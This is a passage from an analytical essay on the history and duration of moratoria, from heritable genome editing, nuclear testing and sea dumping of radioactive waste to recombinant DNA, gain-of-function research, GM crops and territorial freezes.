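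Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubted that either a moratorium or ordinary law would achieve its aims. They preferred an "informed adaptive consensus" among people working in the field. Such a consensus might adapt faster than a treaty, but it relies on much the same peer disapproval that failed to stop He Jiankui.

Some supporters wanted more than a pause. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* backed the call and predicted that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban. Herzog and Parson found the same mix of cautious and principled supporters behind other moratoria.

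The global pledge did not materialise. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019) reports that *Nature*'s own editorial did not explicitly endorse the moratorium. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* records that a World Health Organization committee called heritable editing irresponsible that month but did not recommend a moratorium either. If governments had adopted the five-year moratorium in 2019, it would have expired in 2024, and each would then have had to decide what to do next. The looser restraint they kept had no end date. In March 2023 the organisers of a third summit, in London, again found heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

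In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy bodies proposed a new ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies. According to ISCT (2025), they did so because heritable editing has not been shown to be safe, it has few uses while other therapies are advancing, and there is no global ethical consensus on it. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force.

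A ten-year moratorium from May 2025 would end in 2035. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued against any use of embryo editing for "at least the next 10 years", which runs to 2036. It also called for the moratorium to last until robust ethical, legal and global governance frameworks exist. That second condition makes 2036 only a minimum, so the restraint is open-ended again.

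### Who decides, and on what evidence?

The organisers of the 2015 summit did not say whose consensus they meant. They noted that each nation regulates its own territory but that all nations share the human genome, so it is unclear whether one country's consensus would be enough. Lander and colleagues answered that question by leaving the matter to each nation, but they did not say how to measure agreement. A government could use opinion polls, a referendum, a vote in parliament or a citizens' assembly, and these could easily give different answers.

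A consensus condition doesn't specify how large a minority must be to block a change. At the International Whaling Commission, opponents need just over a quarter of the votes. Under a consensus condition, a small but determined group can cite its own dissent as evidence that consensus is missing. People who object on principle have no reason to stop doing so, whatever the laboratory results. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* asked in June 2025 how anyone would know that society was ready, and none of the statements provides a way to tell.

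Walters and colleagues proposed that the US president appoint a bioethics commission to gather public views, review research on how much agreement exists, and set criteria for when it is enough. The health secretary would have to respond to the commission's reports within 180 days and would make the final decision on each trial. The commission might split, as President George W. Bush's council did over research cloning, but someone would still have to publish reasons for the decision.

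Safety seems easier to measure, but Walters and colleagues give no thresholds in their list of the evidence that a technical committee should review. The list covers whether the edit changes its target and nothing else, how often it works, and whether it has the expected effect on health. The threshold for new mutations cannot sensibly be zero, because children conceived naturally are born with dozens of them.

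Some of the evidence is also impossible to get in advance, so requiring it first sets a condition that nobody can meet without breaking the restraint. An edited embryo can be a mosaic, with the change in only some of its cells, and testing a few cells reveals little about the rest. The organisers of the 2015 summit also worried about how an edit would interact with other genes and different environments. Harm to descendants could take generations to appear.

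A more practical test has existed for decades, at least in outline. Scientists and ethicists who met at Inuyama, Japan, in 1990 expected the debate to become serious once researchers could replace a mutated gene with its exact normal counterpart at the same place on the chromosome. According to Cook-Deegan, they thought such a technique would quite likely be safe throughout development and that researchers would perfect it in other organisms first.

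Base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, now comes fairly close to this for some mutations. The organisers of the 2018 summit had already said that better techniques, including base editing, caused far fewer unintended changes. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that newer work with base editing may make it possible to engineer embryos.

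Meanwhile, the list of conditions had grown. The 2018 criteria included the absence of reasonable alternatives, and the three bodies cited advancing alternatives again in 2025. This condition is reasonable for any risky procedure, but it becomes harder to meet as somatic treatments improve, even if embryo editing improves just as quickly. Scientific progress can therefore prolong the restraint.

In the whaling dispute, scientists finished the work that governments had set them, and governments then had to refuse openly to act on it. Nobody can finish the equivalent work on heritable editing because nobody has specified what it is. Each new panel can truthfully answer "not yet", so the restraint can continue indefinitely without any government openly breaking a promise or anyone acting in bad faith.

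Vague conditions can also weaken a restraint. The organisers of the 2018 summit left consensus off their list of conditions, and they needed no one's permission to do so. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), the three bodies complained about claims that editing should proceed because "the technology is ready". Where no law settles the matter, enthusiasts and sceptics have equal authority to say whether the conditions have been met.

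Defenders can reply that the conditions are demanding because the changes are inherited. The organisers of the 2015 summit pointed out that an alteration would be hard to remove once it had entered the population and would not stay within one country. A mistake would also affect descendants who never agreed to the risk, while waiting mainly affects the few couples who cannot use embryo testing. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and perhaps to accept some vagueness, since nobody in 1985 or 2015 could have written the right thresholds.

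This is a strong argument for a high standard, but somebody can still be appointed to apply it. Britain has such a system for mitochondrial replacement, in which a child gets a donor's mitochondria and, if female, passes them on. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority regulates the procedure. In 2020 the British and American academies used this system as their model for how a country might oversee heritable editing.

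In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan question whether an inherited change has to be permanent. They argue that emerging ways to reverse an edit undermine the traditional case against heritable editing. A reliable reversal would help later generations, but it would do less for the first child, who would already have developed with the edit. Researchers would also have to show that the reversal was safe.

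### A ban that Congress has to repeat

On 18 December 2015, fifteen days after the Washington summit's statement, a rider on heritable editing became law in the United States. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from using its funds to consider research in which someone deliberately creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The FDA must clear any trial of a new treatment in people.

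A trial may normally begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped officials from reading these applications, the trials could have gone ahead by default. The rider instead bars the FDA from acknowledging receipt of an application and prevents the application from taking effect. It applies to privately funded researchers too, since they need the same clearance. It also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which was not its original target.

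Robert Aderholt, a Republican from Alabama, introduced the rider. David Prentice of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed it as filling a gap in the older Dickey-Wicker rider, which only restricts federal money (Charlotte Lozier Institute, *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*). *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) notes that the new rider, like the older one, was due to expire with the fiscal year.

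The U.S. rider banning gene-edited babies nearly disappeared in 2019, after a Democrat-led House spending panel left it out of a draft bill in May, according to Science's *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019). Scientists and ethicists who favoured dropping it argued that the FDA would review applications for heritable genome editing as it reviews any other new therapy. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (2019), Darnovsky replied that the rider was a barrier to reckless experiments like He Jiankui's and had brought the United States closer to most other developed nations.

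On 4 June the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider by voice vote, as Wagner reported in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. Aderholt told the committee that editing embryos had "too many unknowns" for now, according to Scientific American. BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019) reported that several Democrats backed the rider reluctantly and asked for a study of mitochondrial replacement.

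So the rider's supporters had to win a vote to keep it, and they did within two weeks. Without the rider, the FDA could still have refused every application, and dropping it would not have authorised anyone to edit a baby. But *Science* described the change in its headline as dropping a ban on gene-edited babies, and He Jiankui had made his announcement only six months earlier. A legislator who wanted the FDA to review applications risked appearing to support gene-edited babies, and had few voters to gain.

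The yearly cycle also helps keep the rider in place. The rider is part of a spending bill that Congress needs to pass, so few members will hold it up over one clause. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually extends the previous year's terms, including riders. The House spending measure for fiscal 2027 contains the restriction again, as Section 734, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

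The rider also affects the safety condition, because it bars the FDA from considering an application. The FDA is the American body best placed to judge whether an edit is safe enough to try. The advisory committee that might have discussed an application in public no longer reviews proposals. Aderholt's unknowns could therefore shrink a great deal without any federal body being responsible for saying so.

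### Embryo research and the boards that disappeared

American embryo research had already followed a similar sequence. In 1974 Congress suspended federal funding for some research on living fetuses until a national commission gave its advice, due in four months. After the commission reported, new rules in 1975 let most of the work resume, but fetal studies with more than minimal risk and research on in vitro fertilisation had to go to the Ethics Advisory Board.

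The board operated from 1977 to 1980 and found some research on in vitro fertilisation acceptable, but the health secretary never accepted its recommendations. The government then diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission, which could write reports but not review individual projects. This resulted in the de facto moratorium of 1980.

In 1985 Congress added its own moratorium on some fetal research, pending advice from a new congressional ethics committee. The committee operated for eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without having reported. Cook-Deegan writes that the moratorium then became a ban. Congress lifted it in 1993 at the urging of newly elected President Clinton.

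These conditions, which required a named body to review a proposal or issue a report, were far clearer than "broad societal consensus". They still failed, because the body ceased to exist and the restraint could continue without it. Walters and colleagues' commission could fail in the same way, though they tried to reduce that risk by giving it its own funding and legal authority.

The opening after 1993 was short. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and the Dickey-Wicker rider took effect in 1996. An attempt to remove it that July failed. Members had argued bitterly about the rider, with its supporters alluding to Nazi atrocities and its opponents to the Flat Earth Society. Cook-Deegan predicted in 1997 that Congress would have this fight every year.

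Congress renewed the rider each year, but presidents changed its practical effect. President Bush allowed federal money for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, and President Obama extended this to new lines from embryos donated by fertility patients. Researchers still could not use federal money to destroy an embryo, but they could use it to study the resulting cells. The rider probably lasted partly because it no longer blocked much of the work its opponents cared about most. The heritable-editing rider has no comparable exception, although mitochondrial replacement would be an obvious candidate for one.

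### Pressure to go ahead

The 1985 sentence lasted while almost nobody was asking to edit embryos, but in 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to work on embryo editing. They cannot run a trial in the United States while the rider is in force, so they would have to persuade Congress to drop it or run the trial abroad.

The established gene therapy industry mostly supports a moratorium on heritable editing. It has an interest in the outcome, since a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in somatic treatments, the same field the working group of 1985 was protecting. That interest helps explain the industry's position, but it doesn't make its safety concerns wrong.

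Bernardo Álvarez, in *Human germline genome editing* (2026), proposes a new interpretation of Article 13, based on the ambiguity of the phrase "genome of any descendants". Courts or governments that accepted a narrower reading could permit some interventions without amending the treaty. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson instead want scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight before embryo editing moves towards the clinic, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

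South Africa has come closer than most countries to revising its position. Some scholars read the section on heritable editing in its 2024 research ethics guidelines as a step towards allowing the practice. The National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and asked for wider consultation. That consultation began in October 2026 with a meeting in Pretoria on whether heritable editing could become acceptable and what safeguards it would need, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

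## How a suspended activity loses its supporters

Some older activities lost supporters while they were suspended. By the time governments had to decide whether to resume them, fewer people wanted them to, and those who did had a harder case to make. Embryo editing, by contrast, has gained supporters while it has been held back, as the technology improved and companies saw a market for it.

A suspended activity can lose its supporters because they no longer earn income from it. Owners sell equipment they can't use, and specialists retire or find other work. Customers buy a substitute, whose suppliers then have a reason to defend it. This leaves fewer people to lobby for the activity's return. The burden of argument also shifts from opponents, who at first had to explain why the activity should stop, to supporters, who after ten quiet years have to explain why it should restart.

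It is easy to claim that any lasting moratorium lasted because the activity lost supporters while it was suspended, so the claim needs a test. If it is right, support for resuming should be weaker at the end of the suspension than at the start, partly because of the suspension. Activities that were already in decline don't count as evidence, and neither does whaling, because the whaling countries still wanted to resume and other governments found new reasons to refuse.

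### Radioactive waste and the burden of proof

Governments began dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1946. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping the most dangerous kinds, such as spent reactor fuel, but let states issue permits for low-level waste, which is much less radioactive and much bulkier.

The dumping of radioactive waste at sea was growing when governments suspended it. According to Parmentier (1999), in *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea*, four ships dropped 10,000 tonnes in the north-east Atlantic in the summer of 1982, the largest operation on the official record. Japan was planning to dump in the Pacific, and the United States was considering sinking as many as 100 old nuclear submarines. Parmentier was a Greenpeace campaigner and had a strong reason to make the threat sound large, but these plans suggest that dumping would have continued without the suspension.

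In 1983 two Pacific island states, Kiribati and Nauru, pressed for a total ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea. Britain replied that it would stop when "clear evidence was found that such operations were harmful", and several other industrial countries took the same position, as *Sea-Bed Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (1984) records. Spain then proposed a voluntary moratorium while experts reviewed the safety of dumping. It passed by 19 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions; Britain, Japan and the United States voted against it.

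The vote was not binding, and Britain meant to continue dumping radioactive waste at sea. Its National Union of Seamen refused to handle the waste, transport workers elsewhere in Europe joined the boycott, and the organisers called off that year's operation. A table in Sjoblom and Linsley's *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (1994) gives 1982 as the last year of British dumping, so Herzog and Parson appear to be mistaken when they write that Britain went on dumping during the moratorium. Sjoblom and Linsley both worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advised the convention's members on radioactive waste.

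The experts reported in 1985 that they had found no scientific or technical grounds for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. Dumping could have resumed under the test Britain had set two years earlier, because nobody had produced clear evidence of harm. But the members agreed that the report had not shown dumping to be harmless either. They voted 26 to 5, with 7 abstentions, to extend the moratorium with no fixed end date, which shifted the burden of proof to the side that wanted to dump. A new panel was to consider political, legal, economic and social questions as well as scientific ones.

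The second panel finished in 1993. According to Sjoblom and Linsley, none of the technical evidence it received in seven years indicated a significant radiological impact from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. Parmentier stresses other parts of the panel's final statement, about how radioactive material spreads across borders in seawater and how hard it is to monitor or retrieve dumped packages. Each account comes from an interested party, but they are compatible, because a practice can do little measurable harm and still have serious consequences if it goes wrong. The panel's wording was vague enough for governments on both sides to cite it.

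By then most governments had moved away from dumping for other reasons. Public pressure had led some to find other disposal methods. The Independent reported in November 1993 that Britain, France and Belgium had also agreed, under a regional treaty, not to resume dumping for fifteen years. A binding global ban would therefore change little for them in the short run.

Russia was different because it had no substitute for dumping at sea. Its navy was scrapping old submarines in the Far East, where no plant could process the resulting liquid waste. The navy's two storage tankers there were full and falling apart. According to *Russian Dumping in the Sea of Japan* (Lavine 1996), a Russian tanker pumped 900 tons of waste into that sea in mid-October 1993, days after President Yeltsin had signed a declaration in Tokyo calling such dumping a grave concern. Greenpeace filmed it, and Japanese television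 showed the pictures. Russian officials seemed surprised by the anger, since they had told Japan that they would have to keep dumping until they could afford a plant.

Japan's foreign minister telephoned his Russian counterpart, hinted that Japan might provide money and demanded that Russia cancel a second load. Russia cancelled it soon afterwards. The episode also led Japan and the United States, which had both opposed the moratorium in 1983, to support a permanent ban. The convention's members adopted one in November. Five states abstained, including Britain, France and Russia, and none voted against.

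Members could still exempt themselves by objecting in time, and only Russia did. McCullagh, in *Russian Dumping of Radioactive Wastes in the Sea of Japan*, points out that Russia could therefore still legally dump low-level waste. But Japan had promised to help pay for a processing plant, and Russia dropped its plans. It withdrew its objection in 2005. Much as the mechanism predicts, the most determined holdout gave way after it was offered a substitute, though the substitute required another government's money.

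Britain fits this mechanism less well. The Independent reported that in 1993 British officials still thought the sea might be the best place for "large bulky items" such as old submarines. They accepted the ban because the weight of international opinion meant that dumping was "not, in any event, a practical proposition", according to a British statement that Lavine quotes. Lavine concluded that Britain, France and Japan still wished they could dump, and that the ban would not restrain them if public opinion softened. On this account, only half of the mechanism applies, because dumping still had supporters but they could no longer defend it in public.

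Lavine's prediction has not come true, although public opinion has not obviously softened either. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which hosts the convention's secretariat, stated in 2015 that there had been no report of deliberate dumping by members since the ban (IMO). This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it depends on governments being honest. In 1989 Soviet experts declared that their country had never dumped radioactive waste at sea, although it had been doing so for decades.

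IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993) requires members to review the ban every 25 years by completing a scientific study and considering any other factors they think appropriate. The first study was due by February 2019. Members finished it in September 2016 and confirmed the ban, according to IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016). The review was an obvious opportunity for a government that still wanted to dump. If Britain had used it to reopen the question of submarines, the claim that dumping had lost its supporters would look wrong.

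### The test moratorium that collapsed

Nuclear testing has had two long moratoria, with opposite results. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. Fallout from their hundreds of atmospheric tests had caused worldwide protest. The talks stalled as US-Soviet relations worsened, and France, which was outside the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

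In 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. By then the 1958 moratorium, which now comes up in arguments about pausing AI, had been over for two years, and governments had set off some of the largest explosions in history. The treaty therefore did not simply turn a voluntary pause into law, as people sometimes suggest. It was also narrower than the moratorium, since it banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Herzog and Parson argue that the moratorium still helped by showing that countries could stop testing. That may be true, but its collapse in 1961 probably helped too, by showing people what unrestrained testing was like.

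Almost three years without nuclear tests did little to weaken the supporters of testing. The laboratories were still designing new weapons and could check them properly only by exploding them. The 1963 treaty banned the kind of testing for which they had a substitute, and they moved their tests underground.

### Computers in place of explosions

The second set of moratoria began as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union announced one in 1991, after protests over a radiation leak at its main nuclear test site. France followed in 1992, and its example influenced the US Congress, which imposed a one-year halt. President Clinton then extended the halt until a comprehensive test ban treaty could enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. Clinton's condition remains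 unmet, as does the one attached to the Antarctic restraint after 1989.

This time the weapons laboratories got a research programme in return. Since 1993 the United States has maintained its arsenal through Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Scientists inspect ageing warheads, study how the materials behave and simulate explosions on computers. They also carry out subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The measurements improve the simulations, which scientists can check against records of the 1,030 American tests.

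According to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no scientific, technical or military need to resume explosive testing. The programme that replaced explosive testing also gives the laboratories money and interesting work that do not depend on explosions. A laboratory director who called for tests would be admitting that the programme had failed.

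France offers the clearest evidence that the substitute mattered. When it resumed nuclear testing in 1995, President Chirac announced from the start that the series would be limited, and that France would then sign the test ban treaty and rely on simulation. France carried out six of the eight planned tests, partly to collect data for the simulations, and then closed its test site in the Pacific. Protests, which are usually credited with ending this breach of the moratorium, may well have shortened the planned series.

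India and Pakistan, which had little test data, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested them six times between 2006 and 2017. So the countries that broke the norm against testing were the ones for which simulation was the poorest substitute. They were also outside the treaty and had regional enemies, so the pattern doesn't prove that the quality of the substitute decided whether a country tested.

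Simulation also gives the United States a reason to keep others from testing. Experts told Defense News that renewed American tests would lead other countries to test and catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey 2025, in *Experts*). Rusten makes the same argument and thinks China would gain the most, since it has tested far less than the United States or Russia. A government that is ahead can therefore support a norm out of self-interest, even without a binding law. Law also plays some part, because states that have signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect.

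Some nuclear testing skills did decay. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground testing. The association campaigns against testing, and a crude explosion with few instruments would probably take less time. But governments have also paid to slow the decay. The United States adopted a programme in 2002 to shorten the delay, and it, Russia and China all keep their old test sites ready for use. A suspension erodes skills less when a state deliberately stays ready to resume.

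### From Russia's withdrawal to the accusations of 2026

In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and that Russia would not test unless the United States did. On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered officials to immediately start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

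It was unclear what he meant. The energy secretary said within days that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin asked for options for resuming Russian tests, while a spokesman repeated that Russia would keep its moratorium if the United States did. At the UN General Assembly that month, the United States voted for the first time against the yearly resolution supporting the treaty. It was the only country to vote against it, while 168 voted in favour.

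On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called this an outright lie. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network reported two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, twelve seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. These events were far below that level, so the data could not show what caused them. Inspectors could look for other evidence on site, but only once the treaty is in force.

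Such disputes are hard to settle under a norm without legal force, because governments have no agreed way to clear one that has kept its word or expose one that has cheated. Another government can then cite a suspicion to justify its own test. Even so, DiNanno charged that China had hidden a test because it knew that testing would break its commitments. If that is true, the norm failed to prevent the test but still deterred China from testing openly.

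The government also took steps that point away from open testing. On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the country's warheads. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. On 9 October, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) stated that no country was openly violating the treaty, but that Trump's threat remained.

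According to the argument from lost supporters, nuclear testing should stay suspended because the people who once needed it no longer do. A defect that only an explosion could diagnose would have weakened this argument, but the laboratories have not reported one. AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* reports that Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, thinks very small tests would yield extra information but that the stockpile doesn't need them. The pressure to test in 2025, however, had little to do with what the laboratories needed. Trump wanted to match rivals, and Putin responded in the same terms. A substitute for testing can remove the technical reason to test without removing that motive. If the United States tests while its own officials still certify that it has no need to, the substitute will have mattered less than it appeared to for thirty years.

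### Germany's three months

On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. It suspended a recent law that had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors, and the seven oldest had to shut down while experts checked the safety of all 17. An eighth was already offline, and none of the eight restarted. On 30 June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close those eight for good and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three shut down on 15 April 2023.

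Germany had already legislated an end to nuclear power before its brief moratorium of 2011. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that forbade new nuclear power stations and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate. The last would probably have closed in about 2022. Merkel's coalition loosened this law in late 2010 and gave the reactors twelve more years on average. The moratorium came only months later, and the law that followed it restored almost the same end date.

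The pause mostly restored a ban that already existed, but eight reactors closed at once, and the rest got fixed closing dates instead of electricity quotas that owners could move between plants. More importantly, Merkel's Christian Democrats, who had opposed the phase-out of 2002, now voted for one, so no large party was left to reverse it. Fukushima might have produced this change without any moratorium. Two weeks into the pause, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold with four reactors, to lead a state government for the first time.

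Three months is also too short for an industry to lose its skills or its lobbyists. The German nuclear industry had been declining for much longer. No new reactor had started up in West Germany since 1989, and since 2000 the government had guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, which created a rival industry with its own jobs and investors. Even so, the utilities were still strong enough to win the extension of 2010. The safety review did not decide the matter either. In May 2011 the expert commission found that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though some could not withstand the crash of a large aircraft. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years.

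In Germany, most of this loss of support came after the ban. Siemens, which had built the country's reactors, left the nuclear business in 2011. The utilities sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about 2.4 billion euros to settle. Nuclear power's share of German electricity fell from about 22 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2022, while the share from renewables more than doubled.

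Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested Germany's nuclear phase-out, as gas ran short and electricity prices reached records. In March 2022 the economics and environment ministries advised against keeping the last three reactors open. The operators had ordered no new fuel, had planned their staffing around the closing date and had skipped a safety review due in 2019, as the law allowed for plants about to close. Greens ran both ministries, so critics suspected that they had wanted this answer, but the practical obstacles were real. Parliament eventually allowed the reactors to run for three and a half more months.

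Nuclear power had regained supporters among voters and in the opposition by April 2023, when about six in ten Germans told pollsters that closing the country's reactors was wrong. But the big utilities did not campaign for a long-term return. If they had asked to run the reactors for another ten years when energy prices were at their highest, that would have been strong evidence that a decade of preparing to close had not weakened their interest. Their reluctance is weaker evidence that it had, because a company might want to run a reactor and still refuse to invest in one that the next government could shut.

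## Moratoria that ended, and what the record shows about duration

Sea dumping lost most of its supporters while it was suspended. But in the moratoria that ended quickly, the people who wanted to resume stayed organised, and usually someone was responsible for writing the rules for resuming. Gene splicing, altered flu viruses and genetically modified crops are some of the clearest cases. Counting them alongside the lasting cases gives a rough idea of how long moratoria stay in force, but the count needs to be interpreted carefully.

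### Seven months without gene splicing

Biologists published the first successful recombinant DNA work in 1972. Some of their colleagues worried that altered microbes could escape from a laboratory and spread disease, and in 1973 the organisers of a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In July 1974 the Academy's committee of about a dozen eminent scientists called for a moratorium on experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

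Some researchers thought the hazards were too small to justify a halt, but Herzog and Parson report that all of them observed it. They expected it to be short, because the committee had asked for an international meeting to decide what to do next. They also had an interest in showing they could manage the risks themselves, since outsiders might otherwise impose clumsier rules.

At the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with precautions, many of them borrowed from laboratories that already handled highly infectious germs. They kept experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms off limits, along with those using more than ten litres of culture. A minority strongly opposed resuming the other experiments.

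The National Institutes of Health had already created an advisory committee to write guidelines, which started work immediately after Asilomar. The agency chose guidelines over binding regulations partly because it feared that support for the voluntary rules would erode if it took too long. Most private biotechnology firms also followed the guidelines, hoping to avoid tighter controls that members of Congress were proposing. Within months the agency began revising the guidelines, as evidence mounted that the scientists had overestimated the danger. Herzog and Parson know of no hazardous incident in the millions of experiments done so far.

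Scientists could study the risk of recombinant DNA research without doing the experiments suspended in 1974. The main danger was that modified organisms would escape, and a laboratory can test its containment with harmless microbes. For heritable genome editing, however, some of the most important evidence would have to come from edited children. The 1974 condition, that scientists should wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or could contain them, was also vague, but the people applying it had a plausible way to meet it and wanted to do so.

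That eagerness is also a reason for caution, because the people who judged the work safe enough were largely the people who wanted to do it. They concentrated on accidents and did not address deliberate misuse. They turned out to be right about accidents, but that doesn't prove their procedure would have detected a serious danger.

### Flu research, paused three times

In 2011 two teams, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. The researchers said they needed it to prepare for natural outbreaks, while critics feared it could lead to an accident or a weapon.

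In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in their research, partly to explain its benefits. In March they extended the pause indefinitely, and in early 2013 they announced they would resume work in countries with approved guidelines. By then most governments, including the US government, had not adopted specific safety rules, and a risk assessment requested by the National Institutes of Health was unfinished. In *Nature*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained that many flu scientists had used the pause for "self-justification" when they should have been listening.

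The researchers had copied the voluntary halt of 1974 but did not win the same trust. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The funding halt was to last until the government completed a broad deliberation and adopted a new policy. It affected only about two dozen experiments, though some researchers objected that it also covered routine work on seasonal flu vaccines.

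The process took three years, though officials had expected it to take about one. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new system for reviewing proposals. Like the halt on Antarctic mining, this one was to last until new rules were ready, but in this case a single government could write and adopt them.

A risk assessment had largely settled the argument over gene splicing, but one could not settle the argument over flu research. The feared event, a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic, is so rare that its probability is very hard to estimate, and so terrible that even a small probability matters. The Covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, made the subject far more contentious. In May 2025, with the earlier moratorium over and the risk still in dispute, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research,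 this time until officials had replaced the existing policy.

### Modified crops in Europe

European opposition to genetically modified crops was much broader. The "mad cow" crisis had damaged trust in the food industry, most people in several countries disapproved of the crops, and vandals repeatedly wrecked field trials. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimated that protests raised the probability of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is an informed guess at best, since Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in protests against AI.

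In June 1999, twelve European governments announced a halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops. They wanted stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing the crops through the food supply. The European Union passed such rules in 2001 and 2003, and the first new approval followed in 2004.

Throughout the moratorium, seed companies and exporting countries wanted approvals to resume. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a panel found in 2006 that the European Union had operated a de facto moratorium. Approvals had already resumed in 2004, so the ruling cannot have been the cause, although the threat of losing may have helped.

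Better evidence about risk probably did less to reduce the conflict. Scientific reviews had repeatedly found the crops about as safe as conventional ones, but many opponents distrusted the reviewers, and some objected to the power of agricultural companies. Herzog and Parson suggest that the halt may have reduced the conflict simply by exhausting both sides.

The new legislation also contained procedures for resolving deadlocks between governments. In 1999 a blocking minority could stop approvals by withholding its votes. Under the new procedures it no longer could, so the halt could end without the opponents changing their minds. The whaling countries never got an equivalent change in procedure.

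Opponents of genetically modified crops kept some restrictions after the moratorium ended. When Herzog and Parson wrote, nine EU member states still blocked cultivation on their own territory. Since 2015, EU law has expressly let governments refuse cultivation of crops that the EU has approved.

### Three bargains: oil, territory and patents

The halt to drilling along the US–Mexican boundary ended because both countries wanted the oil. Mexico's state company lacked the technology to drill in deep water, and Mexican law barred it from partnering with foreign firms that had the technology. Mexicans feared that American companies would drain shared reservoirs from the other side (the "straw effect"). In 1997 the United States promised not to lease the disputed area until the two countries reached an agreement. A treaty in 2000 created a buffer of 1.4 nautical miles on each side of the line.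 A second treaty, in 2012, set rules for developing shared deposits, and American leasing in the area began in 2014.

The freeze on Antarctic territorial claims has lasted much longer than first proposed. Chile first suggested a freeze of five to ten years in the late 1940s. The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, contains one with no end date. States give up little under it. The seven claimants keep the claims they had, other states can go on rejecting them, and nothing a government does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen its position. Because a new base or expedition wins no territory, governments have little reason to break the rule.

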